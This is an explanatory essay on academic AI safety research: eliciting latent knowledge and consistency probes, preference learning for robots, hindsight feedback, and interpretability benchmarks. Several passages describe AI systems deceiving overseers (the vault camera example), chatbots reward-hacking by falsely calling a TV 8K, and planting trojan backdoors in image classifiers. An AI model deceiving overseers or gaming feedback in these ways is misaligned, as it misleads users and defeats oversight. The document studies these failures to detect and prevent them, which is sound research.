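These experiments examine how the danger of reward hacking changes with a system's ability, which Krueger's group left out of its formal definition. The paper shares an author with *Concrete Problems*, an informal report, so the link between them is documented. Unusually, little of the original idea was lost, because the report was already about ordinary learning systems. But the researchers designed all nine proxies to be faulty, so the five cases of reward hacking don't show how often a carefully chosen proxy would fail.

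### The diamond in the vault

The other paper concerns a problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), at the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), had described a year earlier in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. The problem is how to get an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check the answer themselves. ARC invited questions about the report on the AI Alignment Forum and LessWrong.

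Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. It considers many plans, predicts what the camera would show after each, and carries out the one whose predicted video people like best. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict that video correctly, the system must in some sense know about the picture, but the people watching see only a diamond.

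One obvious remedy is to train a "reporter", an extra part of the network that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, but two different reporters would give the right answers in all of these cases. One translates what the system knows into human terms, and the other predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers would differ in the case of the picture in front of the camera.

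Christiano and colleagues also considered checking whether a reporter's answers are consistent. They suspected that a dishonest reporter could always look consistent, because otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth. They admitted that this argument was far from conclusive.

### Where the paper came from

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns, Haotian Ye and colleagues tested whether they could use consistency to identify true statements from a language model's activations, without being given the right answers and even when the model's own output was false. Burns was then a Berkeley doctoral student working with Steinhardt and Dan Klein, the paper's last two authors, and Ye was at Peking University.

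This is close to ARC's question, and Burns and colleagues cite ARC's report, though only under related work. They say both projects aim to get knowledge out of models when people can't evaluate it, but ARC studies the worst case theoretically while they take an empirical approach. They also thank Christiano for discussions about the work's longer-term impact. In the same month, Burns published a companion post for forum readers repeating the comparison.

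Still, neither text says that the report prompted the project. Burns has said he started with a general intuition that something of the kind should work, got no results for a while, and then had some success with a standard statistical technique. The idea of searching for consistency came last. The problem has a documented link to ARC's report, but the solution seems to have come from the experiments.

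Burns and colleagues presented the paper as a poster at ICLR 2023, with "AI alignment" first among its keywords.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues call their method contrast-consistent search, or CCS. It has four steps:

1. Take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Run both versions through the language model and record its activations.
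3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". This removes most of the difference that comes from the last word, in the hope that what remains reflects which version is true.
4. Train a probe, a simple formula that turns activations into a probability that the text is true. The language model itself doesn't change.

Let *p*⁺ be the probe's probability for the "Yes" version and *p*⁻ its probability for the "No" version. Training lowers the average, over all the questions, of

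loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The probe could make this term zero by always giving one half, so the second term penalises it unless at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero.

| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
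| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

For the first pair, the final estimate is the average of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.85, so the answer is "Yes".

However, swapping the two numbers in any row gives the same loss, so a probe that is wrong about everything does as well in training as one that is right. Someone has to decide which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading gave the higher accuracy on the test questions, and described in an appendix how one might choose without labels. Their choice uses only one bit of information from the answers, but it means CCS can't score below 50 per cent on a test set.

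### How well it worked

They tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets, which included film reviews, news topics, story endings and common-sense questions. The table compares its percentage accuracy with that of the models' own answers, after an adjustment that made each model choose both labels equally often. The last column shows the accuracy of a probe trained on the correct answers.

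| Model | Own answers | CCS | Probe trained with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| Average of these five | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |

The abstract reports a gain of 4 per cent "across 6 models", but the average leaves out T0, which is fair because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. The bigger weakness is that most of the gain comes from T5, and the average over the other four models is just under 2 points. Huben complained in *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, a forum post from the same month, that the headline gain was too small.

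Accuracy was not really the aim, though. Many people would have expected CCS to do no better than chance, because it used no correct answers in training and none of the model's output. Its accuracy also varied about half as much as that of the models' own answers when the researchers reworded the prompts. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8 per cent accuracy across the datasets, so what it had found was not specific to product reviews.

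In the experiment closest to ARC's problem, Burns and colleagues tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with questions answered wrongly. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while that of CCS rose from 82.1 to 83.8. According to a footnote, UnifiedQA behaved much the same when the opening answers were correct, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. The result therefore may not show a model that represents the right answer while giving a wrong one. Burns and colleagues did not test a model that was actively lying, because they knew of no suitable test.

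### What else passes the consistency test

A year later, researchers at Google published a detailed objection, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023). One of them was Rohin Shah, who had argued with Krueger about the value of university posts. Their first theorem shows that a probe can minimise the loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. The probe could give *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 when the number is even, and the reverse when it is odd. The two probabilities always add up to one and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero, and no truth detector could score lower. A second theorem shows that, once a small bias in the formula has been corrected, anyone can reverse an existing probe's answers to any chosen set of questions without changing the loss.

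These theorems show only that such probes exist. Training might not find them, because a simple probe can detect only properties that are easy to read from the model's activations, and the number of letters probably isn't one. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments to see what CCS finds in practice.

In the first experiment, they randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of prompts about film reviews. The CCS probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50 per cent, the level of chance, and many of the probes had learned to tell the two words apart perfectly. Nobody would leave such an obvious distraction in real data, so they tried a more natural one. They told the model that Alice was an expert whose answers everyone copied, and randomly added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead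 of the tone of the review.

In the third, subtler experiment, Alice answered a few sample questions about the topics of short texts. She disliked capitalism, so she answered wrongly when the topic was a company and correctly otherwise. The prompt did not give her answer to the final question, but nearly half the CCS probes still answered wrongly about companies, as she would, while getting the other topics right. Two standard statistical methods were much less affected.

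The experiments with Alice are more worrying than the one with bananas because they resemble the failure in ARC's report. A probe that tracks what some person believes would not help find the picture in front of the camera. But Farquhar and colleagues cautioned that the probe in the second experiment may have detected only whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the word at the end of the prompt, rather than anything about beliefs.

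They also questioned whether the consistency formula mattered. One of the simpler methods in the original paper ignores consistency and finds the direction in which the "Yes" and "No" activations differ most. Burns and colleagues had reported that it scored 70.1 per cent, against 71.2 for CCS, and took this as a sign that truth is easy to find in a model. Farquhar and colleagues concluded instead that both methods find whatever feature is most prominent, which on tidy datasets often happens to be the right answer. Both explanations fit the original results equally well, but only Farquhar and colleagues' explanation predicts the results with "Banana" and "Shed".

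### How many beliefs are there to choose from?

Burns had partly anticipated this. In the companion post, he acknowledged that the paper did not show how to distinguish what a model believes from what a person would say. He suggested that a very capable model might represent only a few things that behave like truth, perhaps its own view and the typical human view. Researchers could find them all, then identify the model's own view by asking questions too hard for any person. On those questions, the probe for human opinion should give probabilities near one half, while the probe for the model's own view should give confident answers.

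Farquhar and colleagues thought there would be far too many candidates, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Burns answered in the post that a model gains little from working out what Bill Gates thinks unless the prompt mentions him. The experiments with Alice don't settle this, since their prompts discussed her at length. But they show that a few sentences are enough to add a candidate, which is a problem for anyone who doesn't control the model's input.

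Burns commented on drafts of the critique, but there is no known published reply. In a forum discussion at the end of 2023, summarised in Metacast's *Discussion* (2023), the critics said they were more than 95 per cent sure that CCS was unlikely to help directly with alignment, and 70 per cent sure of the same for consistency-based methods in general.

The paper addressed less of ARC's problem than its title suggests. ARC wanted a method that would work however training had shaped the system, even for facts that no person could check. Burns and colleagues used questions that people can answer, on models no more knowledgeable than people, which was reasonable, since they could not otherwise have measured accuracy. They also left out the main obstacle in ARC's report, the worry that a reporter would imitate human beliefs. Burns discussed this worry in a forum post that was more cautious than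 the reviewed paper.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

Burns was among those who continued working on the idea. *Unsupervised Elicitation* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) introduced a method that returns to using a model's output. The method searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. Training on these labels was competitive with training on human labels for common misconceptions, school mathematics and judging which answers are helpful. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a chat assistant that did better than a similar one trained with human supervision.

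The method works only when the relevant concept is already salient to the model. The full paper, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), demonstrates this with pairs of poems. The researchers defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun, but they asked the model only which poem was better, and the method did no better than guessing. No method could have guessed that preference, but the example shows that the model's interpretation of the question determines its answers.

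Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, then tested CCS and several other methods under less favourable conditions. They thought earlier tests had been too easy in three ways:

- **Nothing was more prominent than truth.** When the researchers asked whether politicians' statements were accurate, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead.
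- **True and false examples were equally common.** In a test on spotting malicious computer commands, the methods did poorly even with equal numbers, and often did worse when 99 or 100 per cent of the training examples were safe.
- **Every question had an answer.** When the researchers mixed mathematics with political opinions, many methods were at least as confident about the politics. One ended up marking every liberal opinion as correct.

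No method dealt reliably with any of the three, though combining several probes sometimes helped, as did adding easy questions with known answers. Some of the tests were artificial, especially the mixture of mathematics and politics, and the researchers did not try methods that retrain the whole model.

Canavan and colleagues also point out that such failures are dangerous because people most need these methods where they have no correct answers to check against. A method that had picked out the wrong feature could therefore go unnoticed until it caused serious harm. Their study did not cover models that deliberately interfere with the process, which remains the hardest version of ARC's problem.

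Other researchers are still trying to understand and improve CCS, for example in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025). Steinhardt's group has instead trained language models to translate activations into ordinary language. This method, described in the ICLR 2026 paper *LatentQA* by Pan, Lijie Chen and Steinhardt, could in principle answer more than yes-or-no questions.

### Transluce and the group's former students

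In October 2024 Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann launched Transluce, a non-profit that builds open tools for understanding AI systems. They argue in their founding letter that AI companies can't be the main judges of their own systems' safety because they have a commercial interest in the result. Transluce uses AI systems to examine other AI systems, since people can't read millions of activations by hand. One of its aims is to address ARC's question with a software feature that lets users search for cases where a model's activations suggest deception but its output doesn't.

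A forum reader used one of the first tools to examine why a Llama model had said that the word "berry" contains no *r*'s. The tool showed activity in neurons linked to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the reader suppressed those neurons, the model gave the right answer, two.

Steinhardt is Transluce's chief executive and, according to its fundraising page, still runs the Berkeley group. The group's best-known former students also work outside universities. Dan Hendrycks, whom Steinhardt co-advised with Dawn Song, co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. He was also lead author of MMLU, the general-knowledge test that Casper and Hadfield-Menell's collaborators used. Burns was at Anthropic by 2025, though it is unclear whether he had finished his doctorate. It is also unclear whether any of the group's graduates have become professors.

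## Robotics labs founded by Berkeley graduates

Several other Berkeley graduates became robotics professors. Dorsa Sadigh has a lab at Stanford, Jaime Fernández Fisac at Princeton, Andrea Bajcsy at Carnegie Mellon and Andreea Bobu at MIT. Robotics already had its own safety problems, such as cars hitting people, so these graduates could build careers on safety without taking ideas from alignment forums.

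### Advisers and starting dates

CHAI lists Sadigh as a former doctoral student, but Sadigh's Berkeley thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), was advised by Sanjit Seshia and Shankar Sastry, according to its acknowledgements, and neither is on CHAI's faculty list. Anca Dragan sat on the thesis committee and worked closely with Sadigh on the later research. If only doctoral supervision counts, Sadigh's lab descends from Seshia and Sastry's groups, not from CHAI.

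| Professor | University | Doctorate | Supervisors | In post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dorsa Sadigh | Stanford | Berkeley, 2017 | Seshia and Sastry | By 2019 |
| Jaime Fernández Fisac | Princeton | Berkeley, 2018 | Unclear | Summer 2020 |
| Andrea Bajcsy | Carnegie Mellon | Berkeley, by 2023 | Unclear | Hired by May 2023 |
| Andreea Bobu | MIT | Berkeley | Unclear | By 2026 |
| Erdem Bıyık | Southern California | Stanford, 2022 | Sadigh | 2023 |

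Fisac worked at the self-driving car company Waymo between Berkeley and Princeton. CHAI credits Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths with guiding his work on assistance games but does not name his formal adviser.

Bıyık is a third-generation case, though again through Seshia and Sastry. He spent a year at Berkeley with Stuart Russell and Dragan after his doctorate, but a postdoctoral year doesn't create a new link. His thesis, *Learning Preferences* (2022), thanks Sadigh and mentions that he had almost no experience in robotics when he started. He left as a specialist in the method that Sadigh had brought from Berkeley, so the lab probably taught it to him rather than merely attracting someone who already used it.

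### Learning from choices between trajectories

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that learns a reward function by asking a person which of two trajectories they prefer, where a trajectory is the path a robot or car follows over time. According to the paper, few people can demonstrate the right movement for a robot arm with many joints, and even fewer can say how many points a movement deserves, so the method asks them to choose instead.

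The reward for a trajectory ξ is a weighted sum of its features, such as speed and distance from other cars:

*R*(ξ) = *w*₁φ₁(ξ) + *w*₂φ₂(ξ) + …

Here φ₁ and φ₂ are the features, which the researchers choose, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the weights, which the robot has to learn. People sometimes choose the option they like less, especially when the two are close. The usual formula for this gives the probability of choosing A over B as

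P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[*R*(A) − *R*(B)]))

where a larger β means a more consistent person. If the two rewards are equal, the probability is one half.

Suppose a car assigns equal probability to its owner being hurried, with weights of 2 on speed and 1 on distance, and cautious, with weights of 1 and 2. It shows the owner manoeuvre A, which overtakes and scores 2 for speed and 1 for distance, and manoeuvre B, which stays behind and scores 1 and 2. A hurried owner values A at 5 and B at 4, while a cautious owner values A at 4 and B at 5. With β = 1, a hurried owner picks A with probability 0.73 and a cautious one with probability 0.27.

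The owner picks A. By Bayes' rule, the car multiplies each starting probability by the probability of that answer and rescales the results to add up to one:

0.5 × 0.73 / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73

A second answer of the same kind raises the car's estimate of the probability that the owner is in a hurry to 0.88. The opposite answer would return it to 0.5, so one mistaken answer has no lasting effect.

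### Choosing the questions

People won't answer hundreds of these questions, so the robot has to choose them well. Sadigh and colleagues had it design each pair of trajectories from scratch, looking for the pair whose answer would remove the most "volume" from the weights still possible. An answer removes a lot of volume if many of those weights made it unlikely.

This rule can produce questions that people find hard to answer. If two trajectories are identical, the formula above gives each a 50 per cent chance of being chosen under any weights, so either answer removes half the volume. No two-way question can be expected to remove more than that, yet the answer is random and the robot learns nothing from it. The useful question about overtaking also removes half, so the rule rates the two questions equally.

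Bıyık, Palan and colleagues in Sadigh's lab at Stanford therefore proposed in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) that the robot also consider how easy a question is for the person. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) sets out the alternative of maximising information gain, the expected fall in the robot's uncertainty. The overtaking question has an information gain of about 0.16 bits, and the identical pair has none.

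The lab also looked for ways to save people's time. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), the robot prepares several questions at once, because designing each one separately is slow. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) combines comparisons with demonstrations, because a choice between two options reveals little about a reward function with many weights.

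### What the driving experiments found

The 2017 experiments used a driving simulator. In tests with simulated people, whose true weights the researchers knew, the method found the right weights faster than methods that did not choose their questions actively or that chose them from a ready-made set. However, Sadigh reports in her thesis that when the questions no longer had to be trajectories a car could drive, choosing them actively still helped, but designing them from scratch did not.

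The researchers then asked real people ten questions each. Each person rated, on a seven-point scale, the driving produced by the learned weights, by slightly altered weights and by heavily altered ones. People preferred the driving from the learned weights, but most people's learned weights were very similar. Sadigh wrote that the study did not yet show that people could use the method to personalise a car. She blamed the simulator and the choice of features.

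The high ratings could also reflect a sensible default more than anything the robot learned from the person rating it. The robot started with the same reference distribution for every person, instead of with no prior information, and ten answers may not have changed that distribution much.

### When the model of the person is wrong

A reward function learned from a few answers will be somewhat wrong. In another chapter of her thesis, Sadigh examines how wrong it can be before a self-driving car that relies on it has a collision.

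The car plans its route by assuming that a nearby driver will do whatever scores highest on the learned reward function. Suppose the driver's true reward function differs from the learned one by less than δ on every trajectory. It would be impossible to check every function that fits this description, but Sadigh proved that it is enough to check every action whose learned score is within 2δ of the best.

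For example, suppose keeping in lane scores 1.00, swerving scores 0.85, and δ = 0.1. The true score could be as low as about 0.90 for keeping in lane and as high as about 0.95 for swerving, so the car has to allow for a driver who swerves. If swerving scored 0.75, it would rank below keeping in lane under every reward function within the bound.

In the simulator, a lane change stopped being safe when δ reached 0.11, and crossing an intersection stopped being safe at 0.025. Sadigh then used 100 comparison questions to estimate the real error and chose a δ of 0.1, at which the lane change is still safe but crossing the intersection is not.

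This is a robotics version of the problem Ryan Carey raised about assistance games, where a theorem held only if the robot's model was correct. Sadigh's method gives an engineer a number to compare with the likely error. It also covers features the designers forgot, as long as leaving them out doesn't change any score by more than δ. But it can't help much with large errors. Carey's sign error changed the value of an action from −50 to 54, a difference of 104, and with a δ that large, every action in his game would fall within the bound.

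Bajcsy worked on detecting such errors while the robot is running. The Berkeley thesis *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* introduces a monitor that estimates whether the robot's model of a person can explain what the person is doing. When it can't, the robot becomes more careful. For example, a delivery robot might be 90 per cent sure of its model of a pedestrian. The model gives the pedestrian an 80 per cent chance of walking straight on at each corner and a 20 per cent chance of turning, while a useless model would give 50 per cent to each. If the pedestrian turns, the robot's confidence falls to 78 per cent. After two more turns it is down to 37 per cent, and the robot should leave more room.

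The monitor resembles the trial period that CHAI researchers proposed for obedient robots. Both catch only errors that make the robot's predictions worse, a gap that Carey pointed out in the trial period.

### Goals that change during a conversation

Bobu and Fisac have since worked on language models and on problems closer to CHAI's original ones. Bobu worked with Hadfield-Menell's student Rachel Ma and others to extend the assistance game to conversation in *Open-Universe Assistance Games* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025). They objected that the original game assumes one fixed set of preferences, drawn from a list of possibilities given to the robot in advance. A 2026 revision is titled *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*.

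Their example is a shopping assistant. A customer asks for cake ingredients, then says the cake should be vanilla and serve twelve, and mentions only when asked that it can't contain dairy. In the new game, the customer's set of goals can grow or shrink as they talk, and the reward is the number of current goals the assistant has satisfied.

No computer can work out the best strategy for such a game exactly, so Ma and colleagues built an approximation called GOOD. One language model proposes sets of goals that would explain the conversation so far. Another compares the sets two at a time and picks the more likely one. The winner gets two win points and the loser gets two loss points. In a tie, both get one win point if they seem equally likely, or one loss point if they seem equally unlikely.

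The system then estimates each set's long-run win rate as α/(α + β), where α is its winning points plus 1 and β is its losing points plus 1. The assistant acts on a set if this estimate is at least 0.85 and is precise enough. Three wins and no losses give 7/8, or 0.875, which is enough. A set with one loss needs eight wins, which give 17/20, or 0.85. An earlier version of the method, *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024), had a language model play a person with each possible goal and measured how likely that character was to say what the real person had said.

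Ma and colleagues first tested the ranking step alone, on 30 multiple-choice questions. In one version, the correct answer was always among 20 candidate goals. In the other, a language model wrote ten candidates, which might not include the correct one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Correct goal on the list | Goals made up by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing goals two at a time | 100.0 | 33.3 |
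| Asking for the likeliest goal | 58.9–63.3 | 32.2–34.4 |
| Asking for a probability for each goal | 55.6–61.1 | 26.7–33.3 |
| Answering directly, without listing goals | – | 33.3–36.7 |

The ranges cover different language models or amounts of context. Comparing goals in pairs works far better than the other methods when someone supplies the right goal, but it has no advantage when the system must generate that goal itself, which is the case an open-ended game was supposed to handle. The old objection to assistance games, that the robot's list may not include the right preferences, therefore applies here too.

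The full system did better in longer tasks. The researchers tested it on shopping, a simulated household robot and two kinds of programming, with language models playing the users and grading the results. In all four settings, at least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat assistants that relied on the whole conversation or a summary of it, at a slightly higher cost per round. But GOOD had seven configurations and each of the other assistants had one, so GOOD had more chances to come out ahead by luck.

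GOOD also scored much higher on how easily a grader could trace an action to a goal. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the other methods were bound to do badly on this measure because they don't list goals. In a small check, human graders mostly agreed with the automated grader (the correlation was 0.99 for shopping baskets and 0.85 for the robot's actions). Ma and colleagues describe the agents as corrigible, but none of the tasks lets the user switch the agent off.

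### Ratings given in hindsight

People comparing two robot trajectories see both in full before choosing, but people rating a chatbot's advice usually have to guess how things will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. Fisac's group studied this problem with Griffiths, now also at Princeton. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that ordinary human feedback rewards a chatbot for making people too optimistic.

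Their remedy is to show the person rating the chatbot a simulated outcome first. For instance, a customer wants an 8K television, and the chatbot falsely says that a certain set is 8K. Under ordinary feedback, the customer rates the chatbot at once and may be delighted. Under the new method, a language model first simulates the purchase, and the customer rates the chatbot only after finding out that the set isn't 8K. The chatbot can still affect what the customer buys, but not what the simulator reports about the television.

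The paper's theory uses the same formula for choices as the robotics work. Liang and colleagues proved that, if people follow the formula, ratings given after *N* simulated steps get closer to perfectly informed ratings as *N* grows. The most that the missing future can change the difference between two options is

γ^(*N*+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount on later rewards. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this is 9 for someone who sees no future steps and about 0.05 for someone who sees 50.

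Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models to advise customers on shopping, restaurants and online courses. A larger Llama model simulated the customers and made the 10,000 training comparisons used for each task. The researchers scored each customer's real benefit as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that lacked the required feature. For a suitable purchase, the score was the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid, so paying $1,250 when the cheapest suitable item was $1,000 scored 0.8.

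In one shopping experiment, ordinary feedback produced an average satisfaction of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, and an average real benefit of −0.71. Feedback in hindsight reduced satisfaction to 0.41 but raised the benefit to 0.18. The simulator didn't have to be very good, since the benefit was still 0.12 when the small model being trained also simulated the outcomes.

The most persuasive evidence comes from a study of 200 people recruited online. Each person used one of two shopping chatbots and rated it, then learned whether any purchase met the requirement and rated the chatbot again. Buyers could then return the item.

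| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People could hardly tell the two chatbots apart until they saw what they had bought, so a company that looked only at immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. Training with hindsight feedback on shopping alone also raised a model's accuracy on a general set of tests for made-up facts from 0.44 to 0.50, while a model trained with ordinary feedback scored 0.43.

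The study was simpler than real shopping because the researchers told participants what to look for and the chatbots gave replies generated in advance. The method also works only when a computer can simulate the outcomes, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a simulator may not capture long chains of cause and effect.

### Were there forum sources?

By the strict test, none of the three main papers has a forum source for its central idea.

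The 2017 paper on comparisons appeared at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems and builds on earlier machine learning work on ranking. Nobody has identified an alignment forum post that set out the idea first.

The paper on open-universe games, which NeurIPS lists under its original title, also has no forum posts among its 50 references. Its formal model combines CHAI's assistance game with the approach in a 2013 report, co-written by Russell, on planning among an unknown number of objects. The idea that people form their preferences as they go along comes from psychology.

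The RLHS paper is a less clear-cut case, because it cites only one Alignment Forum post, and only for an improved version of a test of truthfulness. Its review of work on reward hacking also cites MIRI's 2015 corrigibility paper and the informal report *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. These citations document a source for the general worry that a system will exploit its reward, but not for the specific claim that raters' forecasts are the weak point and that hindsight fixes it.

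These professors took a good deal from Berkeley, including the assistance game and the habit of treating people's behaviour as evidence of what they want. But they seem to have learned it from colleagues and conference papers, and they did not take up the practice of turning alignment forum ideas into papers.

### The pull of near-term problems

Some forum users argue that the need to publish draws university safety researchers towards problems they can demonstrate now. On this view, new money for safety will mostly pay for chatbots that refuse to explain how to make bombs and cars that hit fewer pedestrians. One sceptic doubted that a student could publish enough for a dissertation on how to align a fully autonomous system with the interests of all humanity.

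According to CHAI, Fisac thinks that designing safe robots in the short term will provide insights for the broader, long-term problem. Others on the forums say that getting AI systems to reliably do what their trainers want would itself be a huge success.

These labs run experiments on lane changes, cake ingredients and televisions, and the critics are right that none involves a system that hides its aims or resists correction. Incentives are a weaker explanation for this, at least in Sadigh's case. Her thesis was already about the safety of cars and other robots, so she did not abandon a longer-term problem to get published. Fisac and Bobu have moved the other way, from robots towards the language models that alignment researchers now worry about most.

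Some evidence also supports Fisac's hope. The formula for choices between trajectories now appears in work on chatbots that mislead their users, though researchers outside these labs also applied comparisons to language models. Sadigh's error bound and Bajcsy's monitor precisely address parts of Carey's objection, which began as a worry about much more advanced machines.

The methods carry over less well to problems that are difficult in a different way. GOOD ranked goals perfectly when they were supplied, but not when it had to come up with them. Ratings in hindsight worked because a simulator could look up whether a television had 8K resolution. An AI system advising a government on its economy might do harm that takes decades to appear, and no simulator could show a rater that outcome in time.

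## Stephen Casper's move from MIT to Harvard Kennedy School

Stephen Casper is the clearest example of a third-generation researcher in CHAI's academic line. Casper was lead author on the first latent adversarial training paper and the 2023 survey of human feedback. Hadfield-Menell supervised Casper's doctorate at MIT, and Casper is now an assistant professor of public policy at Harvard Kennedy School.

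Casper was interested in AI safety before he had an adviser who worked on it. As a Harvard senior in 2020, he had been writing deep learning papers and blog posts for several years and hoped to attend graduate school, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Stephen M. Casper* (2020). SCAI's *Stephen Casper* (2025) lists earlier work at Harvard's Kreiman Lab and at CHAI, where he was an intern with Daniel Filan. Through the internship, he got to know safety researchers at Berkeley. His interest in the subject therefore didn't come from MIT, though MIT may have taught him how to write safety papers that reviewers would accept.

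### The forum series and the benchmark

On 9 February 2023 Casper began a twelve-part series on the alignment forums with *The Engineer’s Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I*. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a neural network. Casper complained that researchers had written thousands of papers on it but produced few tools engineers would use to find and fix faults, and he blamed much of this on poor testing.

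Casper would accept a researcher's claim that one artificial neuron detects dogs if removing the neuron stopped the network from recognising dogs and changed nothing else, because the researcher would then have used the interpretation to control the network. He did not consider it enough that a picture generated to excite the neuron looks like a dog, or that photographs of dogs excite it more than other photographs do. He looked up the four NeurIPS 2021 papers with "interpretability" in their titles and decided that none had tested its method on anything of practical value. He said the same of one of his own earlier papers. A commenter from Redwood Research replied that a lack of useful tools today can be acceptable if researchers have a clear plan that explains it.

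The series partly publicized work that Casper had already done for a NeurIPS paper on the same theme, published later that year. *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023), the first version of that paper, came out in February, and the third post in the series describes it as recently finished and reproduces its results. The series was therefore not the source of the paper. Forum comments could still have influenced the conference version, *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, but not the basic design.

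An older forum post by Evan Hubinger, whose posts were also a source for latent adversarial training, is a better candidate. In August 2021 he proposed that alignment researchers play an "auditing game", an idea he took from Chris Olah's team at OpenAI. One researcher secretly alters a network, for instance so that it labels any picture containing both a cat and a dog as a rifle. Another gets only the altered network and has to work out what changed. Casper and colleagues cite the post for its proposal to test interpretability tools on difficult debugging tasks.

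The post was one of several sources. Computer-security researchers had been planting such faults in networks since at least 2017, and a 2020 paper had tested whether some interpretability tools helped people find bugs.

### Planting a fault

These tools are hard to test. If a tool suggests that a network relies on a certain texture, a researcher usually has no known answer to check this against. Casper and his co-authors avoided this problem by planting the faults themselves. They used "trojans", another name for the backdoors in the latent adversarial training experiments.

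They started with ResNet50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. To plant one fault, they pasted a smiley-face sticker onto about one training image in 3,000, changed those images' labels to "bullfrog", and trained the network further until it called almost anything with the sticker a bullfrog. They planted twelve faults, four of each kind in the table. The last column gives the percentage of new images on which the faults worked, according to Casper and colleagues.

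| Kind of trigger | Example | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley-face sticker makes any picture a "bullfrog" | 92.0–98.0 |
| Style | A piggy bank with the texture of jelly beans becomes a "ruler" | 82.0–100 |
| Natural object | Any photograph with a fork in it becomes a "cicada" | 30.8–42.8 |

Half of the patch and style faults worked on only one category of picture. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points, so someone who checked only overall accuracy might have missed the faults.

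The faults involving natural objects are the closest to real life. A network trained on ordinary photographs learns to associate forks with food because the two often appear together, and may then make mistakes when a fork appears without food nearby.

### Sixteen tools that highlight parts of a picture

The researchers tested 25 tools in two groups. The first group contained 16 attribution tools, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced the network's decision. The researchers gave them pictures that already contained a sticker, which a good tool should have highlighted.

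Most of the tools did badly, but how badly depended on the scoring. The February version measured the average per-pixel difference between a tool's map and a correct map with 1 on the sticker and 0 elsewhere. Most tools usually beat a simple edge-tracing program but nearly always lost to a blank map. Only one tool, which covers parts of the picture to see what changes, often beat the blank map.

A blank map is harder to beat on this measure than it sounds. The sticker covered 64 × 64 pixels of a 224 × 224 picture, or about 8.2 per cent, so a blank map has an average error of about 0.082. A tool that gave every sticker pixel the correct value of 1 and every other pixel 0.1 would have an error of 0.1 × 0.918, or about 0.092. It would score worse than the blank map, even though anyone looking at its map would see the sticker at once.

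The conference version measured correlation instead, which would give that tool a perfect score. It also added a second network. Most of the tools now struggled to beat the edge-tracing program, which most had beaten under the old measure. The tools still did poorly overall on the fairer test, but the change shows how much a benchmark's ranking can depend on a technical choice that few readers will notice.

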